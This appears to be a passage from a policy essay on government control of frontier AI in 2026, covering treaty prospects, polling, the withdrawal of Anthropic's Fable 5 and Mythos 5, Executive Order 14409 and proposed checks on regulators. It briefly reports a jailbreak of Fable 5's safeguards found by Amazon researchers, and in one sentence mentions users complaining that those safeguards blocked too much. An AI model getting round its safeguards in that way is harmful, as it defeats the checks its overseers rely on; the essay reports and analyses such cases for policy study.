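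Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks American confidence in this lead gives Trump room to talk, but he told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so chips will probably be a more urgent subject than a pause.

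### Whether voters would support limits

A treaty negotiated by an American president needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all of them vote. Democrats will have at least 56 seats in January, so they would need up to 11 Republicans even if their own party were united. The president could instead sign an executive agreement without the Senate's approval, but Beijing would know that a successor could abandon it more easily than a treaty.

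Public support could help with either route. Finke considers it plausible that people in the United States and Britain favour limits, but finds little data for most other countries. In an American survey published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it, while 5% preferred fast, unregulated development.

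The 64% includes both people who support a conditional ban and people who want a permanent one, and the institute itself campaigns for a ban. The question also doesn't mention China. Someone could agree that superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety and still oppose an American halt while Chinese developers continued. Pollsters could test this by asking people whether the United States should stop training more powerful AI if China also stopped and inspectors could check both countries, and then whether it should stop alone.

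## Whether government control would bring harms of its own

Voters who want limits on AI may distrust the officials who would enforce them. Both a ban and a graduated regime give someone the power to stop an AI system, and that person could use it to punish a critic or protect a favoured company, or could get the facts wrong. The best evidence so far comes from June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to take two of the country's most capable models off the market.

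### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards and passes some cybersecurity and biology questions to an older model. Amazon's security researchers then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and by Rasser's account the government acted within about 24 hours.

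The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials presented their evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the jailbreak technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

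That account comes from a company with a product to defend, and in late July Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claim. GPT-5.5's ability does not prove that Fable was safe, either. But if Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, it is hard to see why the department restricted one model and left the other on sale. There was also no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic noted when it later proposed one.

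Negotiation was the only quick remedy. On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), but it kept its restrictions on Fable. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. This may be why Rasser counts 18 days of outage and De Mooy counts 19. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

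One customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because the order had cut off its developers in Canada. Its lawyers argued that no statute gave the department this power. They said export law covers technology that goes to foreigners, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. They also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the case after the government rescinded the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). The legal question therefore remains open, and the department could try the same thing again.

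### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that explicitly avoided compulsory licensing. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer select together. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

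The 30-day review comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A full review followed by a 12-day preview like that one would take 42 days, and the order puts no limit on the preview. OpenAI accepted the request but said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default.

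All this happened before the voluntary framework existed. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 13 October, and there is no sign of a release since. Outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether a developer may share a covered model with a foreign government.

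The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but Ball, who worked in Trump's White House, reached the same conclusion in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which carries a notice that it isn't OpenAI's view. He added that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval.

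"Licensing" fairly describes how Fable and GPT-5.6 came to market. Whether it also describes the law is less certain, because no developer has publicly refused a request and released its model anyway. Just Security argues that courts would quickly strike down a compulsory scheme without a statute behind it, but a company would have to be willing to bring that case after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

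### Arbitrary decisions

Arbitrary use of power is the harm with the most direct evidence. The June order rested on a private report, followed no published standard and affected customers who had done nothing wrong. Its defenders can argue that officials who hear of a dangerous flaw on a Friday shouldn't wait for a perfect procedure, and that officials reversed the order in under three weeks. The Center for American Progress itself acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate.

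The suspicion of retaliation stems from an earlier dispute. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had acted illegally and had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes her finding that officials had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. In a separate and narrower case, a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on 25 September (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

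Neither ruling concerned the export order, so neither proves that spite caused it. But Lin's ruling shows that an administration can punish an AI developer in the name of national security, and that a court may take months to object.

### Capture by large firms

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Rasser thinks what happened in June fits, because one company's product came off the market over another company's unchecked claim. The example would be stronger if Amazon had clearly gained. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors.

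Companies can also capture regulation in less visible ways. The two companies with models under restriction in June also had the best access to the officials deciding what to require. Anthropic is drafting its scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and if officials adopt it, smaller rivals will have to meet a standard that their biggest competitors wrote. Those companies also know the most about jailbreaks, so leaving them out would probably make the standard worse. A requirement that costs newcomers a lot and adds little safety would show capture, but nobody has yet pointed to one here.

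The list of trusted partners is more worrying. De Mooy puts it at roughly 100 organisations, with no published criteria for joining. A bank on the list can use a new model to find security flaws in its own software weeks before a bank that isn't. Since developers help choose the partners, they could also favour their best customers.

### Power in one place

The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who uses a secret list to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. He could also hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about speech, because an official who can keep a company from earning revenue can demand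 changes to what its model tells people. Trump has already shown an interest in what models say by issuing an executive order against "woke AI", although nobody has reported that he made such changes a condition of release.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks such control could last. Governments failed to contain the printing press and, in the 1990s, strong encryption, but frontier AI depends on huge data centres and on investment that the government can help or hurt. Whoever controls the best AI can also use it to track chips and detect rival projects. If he is right, a bad system of control would be much harder to undo than most bad regulations.

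A global ban raises the same worry on a larger scale. Under the draft treaty described earlier, the agency's head could tighten the training limits before the council had approved the change, and people harmed by a mistake couldn't vote out the head or the council. Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer part of this worry by pointing out that an agency that stops everyone from building superintelligence holds less power than a government or company that has one, provided the ban also binds armies and the agency itself. An international monopoly would offer no such protection, since the body in charge would own the world's most capable AI.

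MIRI's registration rule would leave homes and most small businesses alone at first, but it would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters as training methods improved. Inspectors looking for a hidden cluster would also need the power to search places where most owners have done nothing wrong. The limits on research would be more intrusive, because they would restrict what scientists may study and publish.

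The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some reassurance, because its inspectors visit private chemical plants but need a warrant under American law if the owner refuses to let them in. Warrants work much less well for ideas in a researcher's notebook than for buildings. Collecting secrets also makes the agencies that hold them a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that malicious actors may seek the model details and threat data that agencies gather under Trump's order, and a worldwide inspectorate would hold far more.

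### Benefits delayed or lost

Legion told the court that the harm from losing Fable was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. A company seeking an emergency ruling has a strong incentive to describe the harm this way, but Legion's Canadian developers did lose the tool overnight, as did everyone else who used it.

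Ball explains why short delays are expensive for developers. A frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If it makes its profit evenly over 120 days, an 18-day outage costs 15% of that profit, and a 30-day launch delay costs 25% while rivals launch on schedule. The loss is much smaller if the review applies to every developer, because all the launch dates move together, and it disappears if officials test the model while the developer runs its own tests. A predictable review therefore costs developers far less than an unexpected delay of the same length.

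Delay can also reduce safety. Developers improve safeguards by seeing how real customers use and abuse a model, and defenders can't use a model to repair their software if they don't have access to it. Rasser adds that customers who fear another sudden shutdown may move to Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. This risk is plausible, but he gives no figures for how many customers moved in June.

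A halt lasting decades would give up much more, including medicines that more capable AI might have found. Whether the halt is worth that loss depends mainly on how much it would reduce the risk, as in the earlier calculation about waiting.

### Models that anyone can download

The greatest harm government control could do without anyone voting for it is to open models. The administration accepted Fable because separate programs block dangerous requests. Leicht points out that this can never work for a model whose weights are public, since users can remove the safeguards. If officials make Fable's safeguards the standard, no frontier model with open weights can pass.

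Officials would have some reason to be strict with open models. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but an order to withdraw an open model would come too late for every copy already downloaded. Review before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for others. But open models let universities and small companies in any country work without a large developer's permission, and Ball thinks bad outcomes are more likely when only a narrow group has the best AI. An American rule also wouldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing their weights. It would be fairer to assess each model with its safeguards removed and clear it if it can't do anything very dangerous.

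### Safeguards against the regulator

Reformers have proposed protections that would each have changed something in June.

| Safeguard | What it would have changed in June 2026 | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published thresholds | Anthropic would have known which jailbreaks could trigger an order | Thresholds go out of date, and developers train models to stay just below them |
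| Deadlines, with release if officials miss them | The order would have lapsed unless officials justified it | A short-staffed agency lets a dangerous model through |
| Written reasons and an appeal | Anthropic could have answered the evidence in front of someone neutral | Part of the evidence may be secret |
| Independent technical staff | Someone with no stake would have tested Amazon's claim | Few people have the skills, and companies pay them more |
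| Expiry dates | Congress would have to renew the power regularly | A needed power may lapse in a political fight |
| Reports to Congress and an inspector general | Outsiders would learn how officials reached the decision | A friendly Congress may not ask |

The deadline and the appeal have a legal precedent. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly, bear the burden of proof and leave the final decision to a court. Courts haven't settled how far the same protection covers AI models, but a statute with these features would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

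Independent staff are the hardest to supply. Ball wrote in June that senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI, the federal testing centre, within days of hiring him, and that its staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Trump's order the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for funding, while agencies keep the final decision. These centres depend on the Defense Department for funding instead, so they would be a better check on companies than on the Pentagon.

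Rasser would put most of these protections into one statutory agency, with CAISI as its technical core, leaders on fixed terms and a protected budget. It would review models for 30 days before release and publish its findings. For an urgent threat, it could hold a 72-hour review and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency independently confirmed the danger and gave its reasons in writing within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and courts could review the result. The response would have to fit the problem, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and closer monitoring.

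This might not have ended the June restrictions any sooner, since 30 days is longer than the 18 they lasted. It would more likely have helped by keeping Fable available while Anthropic fixed the flaw.

A short shutdown order can rest on weaker evidence than a long one because it costs less. As an invented example, suppose a shutdown costs customers and the developer $50 million a day, and the suspected flaw, if real, would cause $10 billion of damage. A three-day order costs $150 million, so it is worth issuing if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 1.5%. An 18-day order costs $900 million, so the chance has to exceed 9%.

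Supporters of a ban will dislike Rasser's burden of proof because it favours the developer whenever the evidence is unclear. A law could divide the burden by requiring the government to justify withdrawing a product people already use, and a developer to justify training a system in the top tier.

Leicht believes that governments will take control of frontier AI whatever anyone says, because the security risks are real. He would therefore divide that power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside organisations. Rasser's agency could be one part of that arrangement, but on its own it would be a single institution that a president could win over.

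Spreading power also has a drawback. Suppose three bodies each have a 10% chance of backing an abusive order and a 10% chance of blocking a necessary one.

| Who must agree | Abusive orders that pass | Necessary orders that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One body | 10% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 73% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 97% |

A two-out-of-three rule does better than a single body on both counts. But the figures assume that the three bodies err independently. If one president appoints the heads of all three, the first row is closer to the truth. Leicht's inclusion of Congress and outside organisations therefore matters more than the number of agencies.

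### When a few companies decide alone

Most of these harms also occur without a regulator. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to partners it chose, and OpenAI kept Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Many users complained that Fable's safeguards blocked too much, and Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public lost whatever good the model would have done. Nobody outside the companies could appeal any of these decisions.

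Customers can usually protect themselves from one company's bad judgement by switching to a competitor, but not from a government order that covers the whole industry. A government can also send people to prison. On the other hand, voters can remove a government, and Judge Lin could overrule the Pentagon, while no election or court chooses who runs a frontier developer. Competition also does little about the most serious danger, because a company that builds an uncontrollable system endangers its rivals' customers as well as its own.

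The arrangement that developed in 2026 has weak protections of both kinds. According to Leicht, developers go along with officials' wishes partly because they fear something worse, and the government needs those developers for its strategic lead and for the stock market. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, there was no order for a judge to review. Customers who looked elsewhere found that the same administration had restricted Anthropic's best models.
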